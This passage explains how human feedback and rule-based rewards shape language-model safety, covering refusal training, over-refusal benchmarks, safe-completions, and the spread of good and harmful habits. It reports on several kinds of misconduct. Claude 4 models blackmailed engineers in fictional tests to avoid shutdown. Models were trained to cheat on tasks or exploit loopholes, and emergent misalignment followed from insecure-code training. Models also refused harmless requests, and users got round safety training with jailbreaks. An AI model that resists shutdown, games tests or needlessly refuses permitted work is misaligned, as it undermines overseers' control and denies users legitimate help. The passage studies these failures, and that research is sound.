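Ouyang and colleagues found no reduction in bias. They used modified versions of two public tests, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, which consist of pairs of sentences that can reveal a social stereotype. In one sentence a surgeon might be a man, for example, and in the other a woman. If the model gives the first sentence a share p of the pair's total probability, its entropy on that pair is

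entropy = −[p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when the model assigns the two sentences equal probability. If one sentence has a probability of 0.9, entropy falls to 0.47 bits. The researchers treated lower entropy as more bias. By this measure, InstructGPT was about as biased as GPT-3, and more biased when prompted to be respectful.

The second finding relies on entropy, which measures how certain a model is but not which sentence it prefers. A model that gives a 90 percent probability to the sentence with the female surgeon scores 0.47, the same as one that gives 90 percent to the sentence with the male surgeon. Ouyang and colleagues thought that instructions had made the models more certain whether or not the preferred sentence was a stereotype. Santurkar and colleagues later found a similar certainty in text-davinci-003's answers to opinion polls. The tests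 give no sign that feedback reduced stereotyping, but they can't show that it increased stereotyping either.

### Teaching GPT-4 to refuse

The InstructGPT researchers left refusals for later work. For GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, OpenAI told its contractors to reward the model for refusing certain kinds of request and for replying suitably on sensitive subjects such as medical and legal advice. This made the model much safer, but it still behaved badly where the instructions to labellers were too vague.

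The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains examples of both kinds of failure. An early version of GPT-4 answered a question about how to create a bomb with an overview that began with choosing a target. An early version also refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, replying that it could not help people obtain harmful products. OpenAI notes that the replies vary between attempts, but a model that answers the first question and refuses the second has not learned which requests to refuse.

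OpenAI added another source of reward to correct this. It gave GPT-4 itself a written set of criteria and had it sort each answer into one of four classes:

- a refusal in the desired style
- a refusal in a poor style, such as an evasive or rambling one
- an answer containing disallowed content
- a safe answer that does not refuse

The training software rewarded the model for refusing prompts that asked for harmful content and for answering prompts that OpenAI knew to be safe. People still wrote the criteria, but they no longer had to judge each answer. OpenAI also had more than 50 outside experts look for dangerous behaviour, and used some of their findings as training data, for example to teach the model to refuse requests for help making dangerous chemicals.

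According to the technical report, GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82 percent less often than GPT-3.5. It followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests 29 percent more often. On RealToxicityPrompts, it produced toxic text 0.73 percent of the time, compared with 6.48 percent for GPT-3.5.

The first figure comes from OpenAI's internal evaluations and is relative, so if GPT-3.5 had answered 50 of 100 such requests, GPT-4 would have answered nine. The figures also don't isolate the effect of human feedback, because GPT-4 had a new base model and the extra rewards, and OpenAI had filtered harmful material from GPT-4's original training text. In a general comparison, labellers preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2 percent of prompts, but OpenAI had removed sexual, hateful and other sensitive prompts.

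Even a model that refuses every harmful request can write stereotyped text in reply to an innocent one. Users could also get round GPT-4's training with specially written prompts, known as jailbreaks. OpenAI concedes in its *GPT-4 System Card*, an account of the model's risks, that its safeguards "are limited and remain brittle in some cases". These weaknesses are one reason to keep a separate content detector as well.

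### Why do models refuse harmless questions?

When a model declines a harmless request, researchers call it over-refusal. It can arise even if every labeller judges every answer correctly.

Suppose the comparison data includes 100 prompts containing the word "kill", of which 90 are harmful. Labellers prefer a refusal for those 90 and a proper answer for the other ten. A reward model that relied only on the word would estimate a 90 percent chance that a labeller prefers the refusal. Under the formula OpenAI used for InstructGPT, it would score refusals higher than answers by log(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20. Reinforcement learning would then train the language model to refuse when a programmer asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). If the data contained as many harmless prompts with the word as harmful ones, the word alone would not predict which reply labellers prefer, and the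 reward model would have to learn what distinguishes the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme version of this problem at OpenAI. Experienced labellers collected four answers to each of several thousand prompts and rated them from 1 to 7. The first model trained on their ratings got a perfect safety score, but only because it refused every prompt in the test, including the harmless ones.

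The labellers had not asked the model to refuse harmless questions. The data included a low-rated refusal for only a third of the harmless prompts, because the instructions called for varied answers without saying how often one should be a refusal. The reward model was therefore trained on three times as many high-rated refusals as low-rated ones, and it scored refusals of harmless questions almost as highly as helpful answers. These ratings made up only 1 percent of the reward model's data, but they were enough to spoil the result. The researchers fixed the problem by adding a low-rated refusal, taken from a list of about 50, to the data for every harmless prompt.

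*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a public test for over-refusal. It contains 250 questions that sound harmful but aren't, such as how to kill weeds or how to steal a car in a video game, and 200 harmful requests, most of which differ from a harmless one by only a few words. The researchers read and classified all the replies themselves. A reply counted as a partial refusal if, for example, it warned that killing time at an airport is dangerous and then suggested ways to do it.

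| Model | Harmless questions refused | Partly refused | Harmful requests answered in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 0% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 0.5% |

GPT-4 had the best balance between refusing harmful requests and answering safe ones. Of the 16 safe requests it fully refused, 13 concerned private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. Meta's Llama 2 was far more cautious. Even without its system prompt, it refused to help a user beat their partner at checkers.

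Röttger and colleagues think the models had learned to react to particular words instead of the meaning of the whole question, as OpenAI's early content detector had. They couldn't confirm this because Meta and Mistral had not published their training data. Feedback can't be the whole cause, since removing a few lines of instructions from Llama 2 cut its full refusals by more than half.

The test uses short English questions, some of which few people would ask, so its percentages don't show how often users met a refusal in practice. Röttger and colleagues accept that some over-refusal may be worth tolerating. If a model will explain how to commit any crime "in a video game", people will use that phrase to get round its training.

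### Scoring answers against written rules

Mu and colleagues proposed to replace labellers' safety ratings with rewards based on explicit rules. Their method develops the one OpenAI had used for GPT-4, and works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers write a policy that says which requests call for a refusal, which for a gentler reply (for example, to someone considering self-harm), and which for a normal answer.
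2. They break the policy down into simple statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user".
3. A language model reads each answer and estimates the probability that each statement is true.
4. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, and adds the total to the score from an ordinary reward model, which has learned only from rankings of helpfulness.
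5. The language model trains against the combined score with PPO, as InstructGPT did.

The combined reward is

R = R_help + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here R_help is the ordinary reward model's score, the φs are the probabilities of the statements, and the ws are the weights. OpenAI also included probabilities for broader classes, such as "ideal answer", for a total of 18 to 23 terms, depending on the kind of reply the policy requires.

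To choose the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers of known quality to each training prompt. For each pair of answers, the loss is

loss = max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

It is zero once the better answer scores at least one point higher than the worse one. Suppose a user asks for malware, and the weights are 1.5 for refusing, −1.2 for criticising the user and −1.5 for disallowed content.

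| Answer | Helpfulness score | Added by the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.5 | +1.5 | 2.0 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.4 | +0.3 | 0.7 |
| Working malware | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

The order is right, and the polite refusal scores more than a point above both others. But the lecture scores only 0.2 above the malware, which gives a loss of 0.8, so the software would keep adjusting the weights. With so few weights, this takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

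The method still needs some human judgment. Researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to check and improve the instructions for the model that judges the statements. That model also has to be capable. The largest version judged 94 percent of the statements correctly, and the smallest 44 percent.

Rules are easier to correct than ratings. When labellers ranked replies to people considering self-harm, some favoured those that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which is no use to someone in another country. OpenAI would have to relabel the answers or collect new ones to correct the ratings, but it can correct a rule by rewriting it and training the model again.

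Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. Members of the research team judged the replies to 283 harmless prompts and 70 that called for a refusal, without knowing which version had written each reply.

| Safety training | Answers free of disallowed content | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness rankings only) | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Labellers' ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
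| Written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The researchers say their method is about as safe as human feedback and refuses far fewer harmless requests. They combine the two columns into an F1 score, a type of average, which is 97.1 for the rules and 91.7 for the labellers' ratings. But the version with no safety training also scores higher than the one trained on ratings, at 95.8, so unsafe answers evidently count for little in the score.

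The percentages work out to about 43 wrongly refused prompts and no unsafe answers for the version trained on ratings, and about eight wrongly refused prompts and ten unsafe answers for the version trained on rules. On this set of prompts, the rules are better only if an unsafe answer is less than about three and a half times as bad as a needless refusal. Harmless requests are much more common in ordinary use than in this set, which favours the rules. But most people would probably consider an unsafe answer about weapons far more than three and a half times as bad as a needless refusal.

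The gap in safety was wider on 790 prompts that a detector had flagged as unsafe in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Three automatic checks found disallowed content in 4 to 5 percent of answers from the version trained on rules and 0.2 to 1.2 percent of answers from the version trained on ratings, a larger difference than "comparable" safety suggests.

The experiment also doesn't show that using labellers inevitably makes a model overcautious. Their ratings were badly balanced, and better-balanced ratings might have worked as well as the rules. Rules and ratings can also work together. When the researchers added the rules to a reward model trained on the labellers' safety ratings, over-refusals fell by about 16 percentage points.

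### Judging the answer instead of the request

Mu's method still sorts requests into those to answer and those to refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) that this works badly when the user's purpose is unclear. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse harmful requests, twice for the same technical details of igniting a pyrotechnic charge. It fully answered the request that sounded like an engineering problem and refused the one with blunter wording.

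Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges how dangerous the answer is. Training begins with supervised fine-tuning. One model is given the safety policy, reasons about a request and writes a reply, and another model discards unsafe replies. The model in training then learns to produce the same reasoning and reply without being given the policy. The trained model can answer in full, give general information without the dangerous details, or decline and suggest something else.

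In the reinforcement learning stage, one reward model scores how safe the answer is, s, and another how helpful it is, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering a useful alternative. The scores below are invented examples for a request that could be innocent or dangerous.

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
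|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Some risky detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| General overview with safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

Because the helpfulness and safety scores are multiplied, a seriously unsafe answer scores low however helpful it is. A bare refusal also scores low, so training encourages the model to offer whatever help it safely can.

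OpenAI changed its policy to match. It used to treat a question about how car thieves work as a request for criminal advice, but the model may now describe common methods in broad terms. The user's purpose still matters, so the model should refuse to give even general information to somebody who says they want to blow up a building.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many ways. Reviewers from outside OpenAI, who did not see its policy, judged replies to 2,000 prompts related to illegal behaviour.

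| | Refusal training | Safe-completions |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model: judged safe | 87% | 90% |
| Smaller model: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5: judged safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The comparison between the smaller models is better evidence for the method, and shows a large gain in helpfulness and a small one in safety. It doesn't show that the method works better than human feedback, because the older models had learned to refuse by reasoning about OpenAI's written policy, not from labellers' safety ratings. In this comparison, people's judgments were used to test the models.

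OpenAI also had a model grade replies to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on requests with an unclear purpose and by 10 on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. On questions related to biological weapons, the grader rated 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. But in the controlled comparison, the new method did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with illegal acts.

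The automatic helpfulness scores need careful interpretation because the scale, which runs from 1 to 4, defines a bare refusal as 1, a refusal with safety information as 2, and one with a useful alternative as 3. A model that learns to add alternatives to its refusals will therefore gain up to two points, even if some users find the additions tiresome. The human reviewers' preferences are more convincing evidence of helpfulness, since nobody told them that a longer refusal was better.

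*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a general shift from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method keeps the decision to refuse but is meant to make the refusal more constructive.

### What do tests from outside OpenAI show?

OpenAI designed and ran both sets of experiments, although Mu and colleagues also used the harmless questions from XSTest. On those questions, the version trained on rules avoided refusing 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 95.5 percent for the version trained on labellers' ratings. The difference was much larger in OpenAI's own evaluation.

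The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) compares how often models refuse requests. The developers of Hermes 4, a rival model, wrote 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models usually refuse, and used another company's model to identify the refusals. A higher score means fewer refusals, except in three categories, including self-harm, where refusing raises the score.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
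| Hermes 4, with reasoning | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.2 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 |

GPT-5 refused more of these prompts than GPT-4o did, but this doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's results. The test's developers chose requests that models tend to refuse, so a low score can reflect good judgment as well as excessive caution. Their own model also scored highest on the test.

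Such tests can also miss the improvement that safe-completions are meant to bring. If GPT-5 declines to give dangerous details but explains where to find a qualified professional, a grader looking for refusals may record the reply as one. XSTest also counts a reply that offers only alternatives as a full refusal. That is fair for a harmless question, because telling someone how to decorate a piñata doesn't answer their question about how to smash it.

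## What happens on topics the feedback did not cover?

Human feedback changes how a model behaves on topics that no labeller judged, but unevenly. InstructGPT followed instructions in French and answered questions about code after training on very few examples of either, but it accepted the false premise when asked why it is important to eat socks. General habits seem to carry over to new topics more easily than facts do, and harmful habits can carry over too.

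### What was in the data?

OpenAI's labellers recorded some features of the prompts they worked on. Ouyang and colleagues report the percentages, and the table converts them into approximate numbers of training prompts.

| Prompt | Reward model | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Contains sensitive content | 6.9% (about 2,300) | 0.9% (about 115) |
| Asks for an opinion | 7.7% (about 2,600) | 8.6% (about 1,100) |
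| Asks for a moral judgment | 1.1% (about 365) | 0.3% (about 40) |
| Sets a safety rule for the answer | 0.4% (about 130) | 0.3% (about 40) |
| Sets some other rule, such as a word limit | 26.3% (about 8,700) | 25.6% (about 3,300) |

The numbers are rough because labellers did not answer every question about every prompt. "Sensitive" also covered political, sexual, violent and judgmental text, so each of these subjects accounted for only part of the 2,300. The labellers wrote example answers to only about 115 sensitive prompts, so InstructGPT had few tactful replies to imitate and depended mostly on rankings for these prompts.

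OpenAI published the kinds of request its customers made, such as brainstorming or open questions, but not the subjects of those requests, so nobody outside the company can say how many comparisons concerned vaccines, tenancy law or the First World War.

An automatic classifier identified about 96 percent of the data as English, and Ouyang and colleagues think the true share may be 99 percent or more because the classifier makes mistakes. That leaves between 1,000 and 5,000 prompts in all other languages, including prompts OpenAI set aside for testing. The researchers list 36 of these languages, including Esperanto and Tibetan but not Bengali or Tagalog, although Bangladeshis and Filipinos were the two largest groups in the survey of labellers.

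### Why are scores on other topics guesses?

If none of the ranked answers concern tenancy law, training never directly corrects how the reward model scores answers about it. The model still scores them, because it scores any text it receives, and reinforcement learning uses those scores like any others.

On topics the feedback did not cover, the reward model extrapolates its scores from the pairs labellers ranked. It began as a version of GPT-3, so it had already learned a lot about law, medicine and most other subjects. Training it on one subject also shifts its scores on others, in ways the labellers' judgments don't fully determine.

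Suppose labellers compared true and false answers about medicine and race, but never about law or history, and preferred the true answer 90 percent of the time. Imagine a very simple reward model that only looks for falsehoods:

score = −(aF + bM + cR)

F is 1 if the answer contains any falsehood, M is 1 if it contains a medical falsehood, and R is 1 if it contains a racial one. Otherwise they are 0. Training sets the penalties a, b and c for F, M and R respectively. The total penalty is a + b for a medical falsehood and a + c for a racial one, but only a for a legal or historical falsehood.

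Under the formula OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a 90 percent preference corresponds to a gap of 2.20 between the scores. Training therefore makes a + b and a + c both equal to 2.20, but many values of a would allow this. The table shows the reward model's prediction of how often a labeller would prefer the true answer in two extreme cases.

| Subject | Compared in training? | Narrow generalisation (a = 0) | Broad generalisation (a = 2.20) |
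|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Yes | 90% | 90% |
| Race | Yes | 90% | 90% |
| Law | No | 50% | 90% |
| History | No | 50% | 90% |

Both versions fit the labellers' judgments on medicine and race equally well, so OpenAI would have to test its model on topics the feedback did not cover, such as law or history, to find out which version it had.

The outcome depends on the model's starting point and on how training selects among solutions that fit the data equally well. If training keeps a² + b² + c² as small as possible, a is two-thirds of 2.20, and the reward model predicts that labellers will prefer true legal answers 81 percent of the time. With k subjects in the data, the fraction is k/(k + 1), so nine subjects would raise the prediction to 88 percent. In this example, comparisons on a new subject would change the prediction for legal answers, but thousands more medical comparisons would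 not.

Real reward models don't have three labelled penalties. Even one that generalised broadly could penalise only the falsehoods it detected. It might tend to score true answers higher on every subject and still fail to penalise an answer that gave the wrong year for a treaty.

Style carries over to new topics more easily. A confident tone or a tidy list looks much the same in an answer about law as in one about medicine, so a reward model that has learned to score these features highly can do so on any subject. Training may therefore make answers on uncovered subjects look better without making them more accurate.

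### False premises, languages and tools

InstructGPT's answer about the socks fits this pattern. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model wrote that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, and offered several other theories. It added that there was no hard scientific evidence and that people should decide for themselves. The answer has the balanced tone that labellers had rewarded elsewhere, but it doesn't correct the question's false premise.

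Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because few training prompts contained a false premise. OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluation told labellers that a good answer should reject false premises, but labellers used those instructions to grade the finished model, so they couldn't affect its training. The researchers chose the prompt to illustrate the fault, so it doesn't show how often InstructGPT made this mistake.

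Lack of coverage doesn't explain every failure, because some tasks are hard for a model however many examples it has seen. More than a quarter of the prompts set an explicit rule for the answer, yet InstructGPT still struggled with requests that combined several rules, such as one for a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions written in other languages. OpenAI tested its truthfulness and offensiveness in English, so it is unknown whether the model was less truthful or more offensive in other languages. There is good reason to expect weaker safety in a language such as Swahili, because the reward model was trained on few Swahili comparisons. The content detector, which might have caught the language model's mistakes, was also trained mostly on English. A model might therefore be able to answer an ordinary medical question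 in Swahili but fail to detect that its answer was dangerous. People who want harmful answers can also look for areas that training covered thinly.

A model can face a familiar subject in an unfamiliar situation. Researchers at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, found that the company's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In these tests, the models could act on their own using tools such as email software. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace most of the problem to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. They suggest that where such training is thin, a model falls back on what it learned from its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous machines.

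Two of their experiments support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the safety training was partly tied to the character it had learned to play. The researchers also trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs before its chat training. Although the stories were not written to resemble the tests, the model misbehaved significantly less often.

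Anthropic's existing reward model seems to have had the same gap. When Kutasov and colleagues used it to select good examples for further training, the results were worse than when they asked a language model to remove the bad ones. They believe the reward model was poor at identifying appropriate behaviour in this setting.

### Does training for truth teach politics?

Feedback can also change a model's scores on a subject that the feedback barely mentions. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using four collections: TruthfulQA, facts from Wikipedia, school science, and simple facts and falsehoods that language models had written. About 2 percent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 percent of the other collections was political, and the researchers removed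 the political content they found before they trained the models.

They then scored 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on the same topics. Across three model sizes and four collections, the left-wing statements received higher scores on average in 11 of the 12 combinations. Larger models usually leaned further left.

The size and direction of the lean depended on the topic. Each number in the table is the sum of Fulay and colleagues' estimate of the overall lean and their adjustment for that topic. A positive number means right-wing statements scored higher.

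| Topic | Right-wing score minus left-wing score |
|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 |
| Climate change | −0.07 |
| Taxation | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 |

These differences are small. Under OpenAI's formula, even the gap for labour unions would correspond to a preference of about 56 to 44. But reinforcement learning can amplify a small, consistent difference in scores, and users might notice the result.

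The cause is unclear. A simple model that only counted short runs of words did not show the same pattern on three of the four collections, so differences in wording probably don't explain most of it. The original training text may have linked certain political positions with scientific or factual writing. Some of the left-wing statements may have been more accurate, although many political statements express values that can't be true or false. GPT-3.5 wrote the pairs and may have made one side more persuasive. The researchers used American ideas of left and right, and did not train a chatbot with these reward models.

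Fulay and colleagues also found a left-wing lean in three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences. But Elle, using opinion-poll questions, found that seven other public reward models were closest to less educated people in the American South. The two studies used different models and different kinds of question, so neither result should be taken as typical of reward models.

### Habits that spread

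Ouyang and colleagues give two examples of InstructGPT doing well on kinds of request that were rare in its training data. They asked it in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, and it wrote one. GPT-3 responded with three more story ideas. They also showed both models a short computer program and asked what one of its lists was for. InstructGPT gave a sensible explanation that wasn't quite correct, while GPT-3 turned the question into a multiple-choice test.

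The feedback probably didn't teach InstructGPT much French or programming. GPT-3 could already write in French, and it answered the programming question about half the time when the researchers repeated it. The habit of treating text as a request seems to have carried over to these topics. The researchers chose these prompts and did not measure how often InstructGPT succeeded on similar ones, so the examples show that the habit can carry over, but not how reliably it does.

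Harmful behaviour can spread in a similar way. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with deliberate security flaws, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect with other harmful training data, with reinforcement learning, and in models without safety training.

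They explain it in terms of personas, which are characters a model learns to imitate from its original training text. When they compared the model's internal activity before and after the harmful training, they found a pattern associated with a toxic character, and the strength of this pattern predicted whether a model would misbehave. If training a model to write insecure code makes this character more active, the model will also answer other questions in that character. Further training on just a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

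In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. Its score on HealthBench, a medical test, fell by 0.35, as expected. Its scores also fell by 0.36 on a general test of misalignment and by 0.46 on a set of questions about alignment, neither of which concerned health.

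Other studies have found limits to this spread. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that narrow harmful training affected answers to some questions much more than others. The model's internal activity before that training partly predicted which ones, so the model's existing tendencies matter as well as the new data.

The form of the data matters too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the source of these harmful characters and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training models on those documents did not reliably make them misbehave, but training them on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. Training on stories about a villain seems to affect a model less than training on a villain's replies.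 Labellers' demonstrations are also replies that the model is trained to produce, which may help explain why a fairly small number of them can change its behaviour so much.

A new habit can also stay confined to the role in which a model learned it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers taught a model to exploit loopholes in its tasks while a prompt told it to play a character, such as a competitor. They then measured how confined the habit was to that character. When they first trained the character to write more like the model's normal self, this measure fell from 34.6 points to 2.0, so the habit had spread almost completely beyond the character. For a character called Playful Mentor, it fell from 18.5 points to about zero.

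### Does good behaviour spread as readily?

Jagadeesh and colleagues ran the most direct test. They wrote descriptions of 15 desirable traits, including honesty, fairness and caution about risk, and had a language model create difficult conversations that called for them. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. They then continued a model's reinforcement learning with these conversations replacing 5 percent of its usual data, and compared it with a model that had the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

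In one version, the new conversations were all about health. The model did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and 14 of these improvements were statistically significant. It did significantly worse on one test. On programming tasks that could be passed only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Its score for avoiding deception in its reasoning rose from 0.60 to 0.66.

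In the reverse test, the researchers left out all conversations about health and science, and the model still improved on health questions. When trained on conversations from all 12 subject areas, the model improved on 44 of 53 tests that they had not used in training and got significantly worse on three. The average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

The traits rewarded in training mattered more than the subject of the conversations. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they chose. Rewarding the desirable traits improved its results on seven of them. This is a reason for concern about InstructGPT, because its labellers had put helpfulness first. Training on their rankings may have made the model better at following instructions on topics the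 feedback did not cover, without making it much more honest or cautious there.

The new training also made the model refuse more often. On the alignment tests, it refused 23.9 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the comparison model, and in everyday conversations the rate rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. Refusals can't account for the whole improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only prompts that both models had answered. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. On 16 tests based on real users' conversations, the average gain was 3.6 points, much smaller than the overall average.

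The two experiments show that both harmful and good behaviour can spread, but not which spreads more easily. Training on bad medical advice lowered the score on the general misalignment test by 0.36, while good health training raised it by only 0.04, a gain that could easily be chance. But the model in the second experiment already scored 0.84 out of 1, so it had little room to improve, and the experiments used different training methods.

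Good behaviour is probably not a single trait that a developer can strengthen. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI's models across many alignment tests and found that a model's rank on one test was only weakly related to its rank on another, with an average correlation of about 0.11. That is more than chance would produce, so the tests have something in common, but a good result on one is only weak evidence of a good result on another.

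Training a model in desirable traits may also limit damage from later harmful training. The researchers gave the same harmful medical training to a model that had already learned these traits. Its score on the general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model without the earlier training, although its medical answers became almost as bad. The comparison model had not had any of this reinforcement learning, so a long period of ordinary reinforcement learning might have given similar protection.

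These experiments are good evidence that a model can generalise from a narrow set of good examples. They are weaker evidence about what the 40 contractors' judgments achieved, because they all used written criteria to score answers, whereas InstructGPT learned from people's rankings.

### Collecting examples for the gaps

The most obvious remedy for a gap is to collect feedback on it. Ouyang and colleagues suggested asking labellers to look for the model's worst answers, correct them and add the results to the training data. They thought this could greatly reduce the problem with false premises. Collecting feedback works only for gaps that somebody finds, and a developer can't find them all.

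The new examples can also be too narrow. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 scenarios in which an AI resisted temptations very similar to those in their tests. The share of tests in which the model misbehaved fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the answers in the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the share fell to about 3 percent. With almost three times as much data, it fell to about 1 percent.

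Another set of training examples was very different from the test. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, without facing the dilemma itself or using any tools. Three million tokens of this material produced the same improvement as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, and the resulting model also behaved better on a broader assessment. A model trained on near-copies of a test may also pass it while still misbehaving elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail in them, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

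*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) uses small models to test the effect of including reasons in training. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to put its final answers to maths problems in a box, and checked whether it did the same for other questions. The behaviour spread more widely when the training included the reason for it. They also tested concern for animal welfare and resistance to being shut down. Developers usually want to prevent the latter, so explaining the reasons for a behaviour evidently helps spread it whether or not the behaviour is good.

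### Written principles and AI raters

People are too slow and expensive to judge answers on every topic, so developers have increasingly turned to AI raters. In Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. A later stage trains the model using an AI's judgments of which answers follow the principles better. An AI rater can judge as many answers as a developer can generate, on any subject and in any language it can read.

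But the AI rater also extrapolates from its own training when it judges answers on an unfamiliar topic. If it has learned a legal myth as fact, it will reward answers that repeat the myth, and instructing it to prefer honest answers won't correct the mistake. It will apply the same mistake to every answer it judges, whereas forty people would probably not all believe the same myths.

Results depend heavily on the quality of the principles and how a developer applies them. To produce their examples of ethical advice, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the character the company wants Claude to have. A model trained without this step misbehaved in 19 percent of tests, compared with about 1 percent with it. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which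 reduced its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, still far from safe.

Developers can also gain some control over how a model generalises from examples by first teaching it written principles. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a set of principles before giving them examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which principles the documents discussed. The examples alone did not determine how the models would generalise, just as the comparisons about medicine and race did not determine the penalty for legal falsehoods.

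In 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason through a written safety policy before answering. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, this improved safety in situations unlike those in training. A model that has learned a rule about dangerous medical advice can apply it to a drug that no labeller asked about, if it recognises that the rule is relevant.

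That condition can fail, as it did when o3 answered the pyrotechnics question in one wording and refused it in another. A policy may also not cover a new kind of request, or may contain conflicting rules. Even a detailed safety policy does not help a model determine whether a historical date is correct. The rule-based rewards that OpenAI developed for refusals have the same limitation, because they score an answer only on the points somebody thought to write down.

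### Can AI find the repairs?

A newer approach is to have AI systems design the training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and social bias. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score from a separate program. It kept trying for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

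For each problem, the score was the geometric mean of the results from three to five tests, so failing to improve on any one test reduced it to zero. This pushed the agents towards methods that worked on all of the tests. For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a further test that the agents did not know about. When the researchers let agents work towards only one test, the improvement did not generalise, so variety mattered here as it did in the example of the simple reward model.

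One of the winning methods dealt with a problem much like the one with the socks. The agents gave a small model false statements such as "the capital of Australia is Sydney" and trained it to correct them before continuing. They paired each false statement with a true one worded the same way, so that the model could not succeed by contradicting everything. The method closed 82 percent of the gap between the model's original score for deception and a perfect one. But it relied on simple facts the model could already supply, about capitals, currencies and the like, and would not help with a false premise that matched the model's own answer.

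The agents' best methods also scored higher than ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but the researchers had one attempt each, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 percent on safety, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full training. Chen and colleagues contrast this with the more than 1.4 million human comparisons that Meta used for Llama 2. However, the trial measured only the ten problems, and the early version had already had some safety training.

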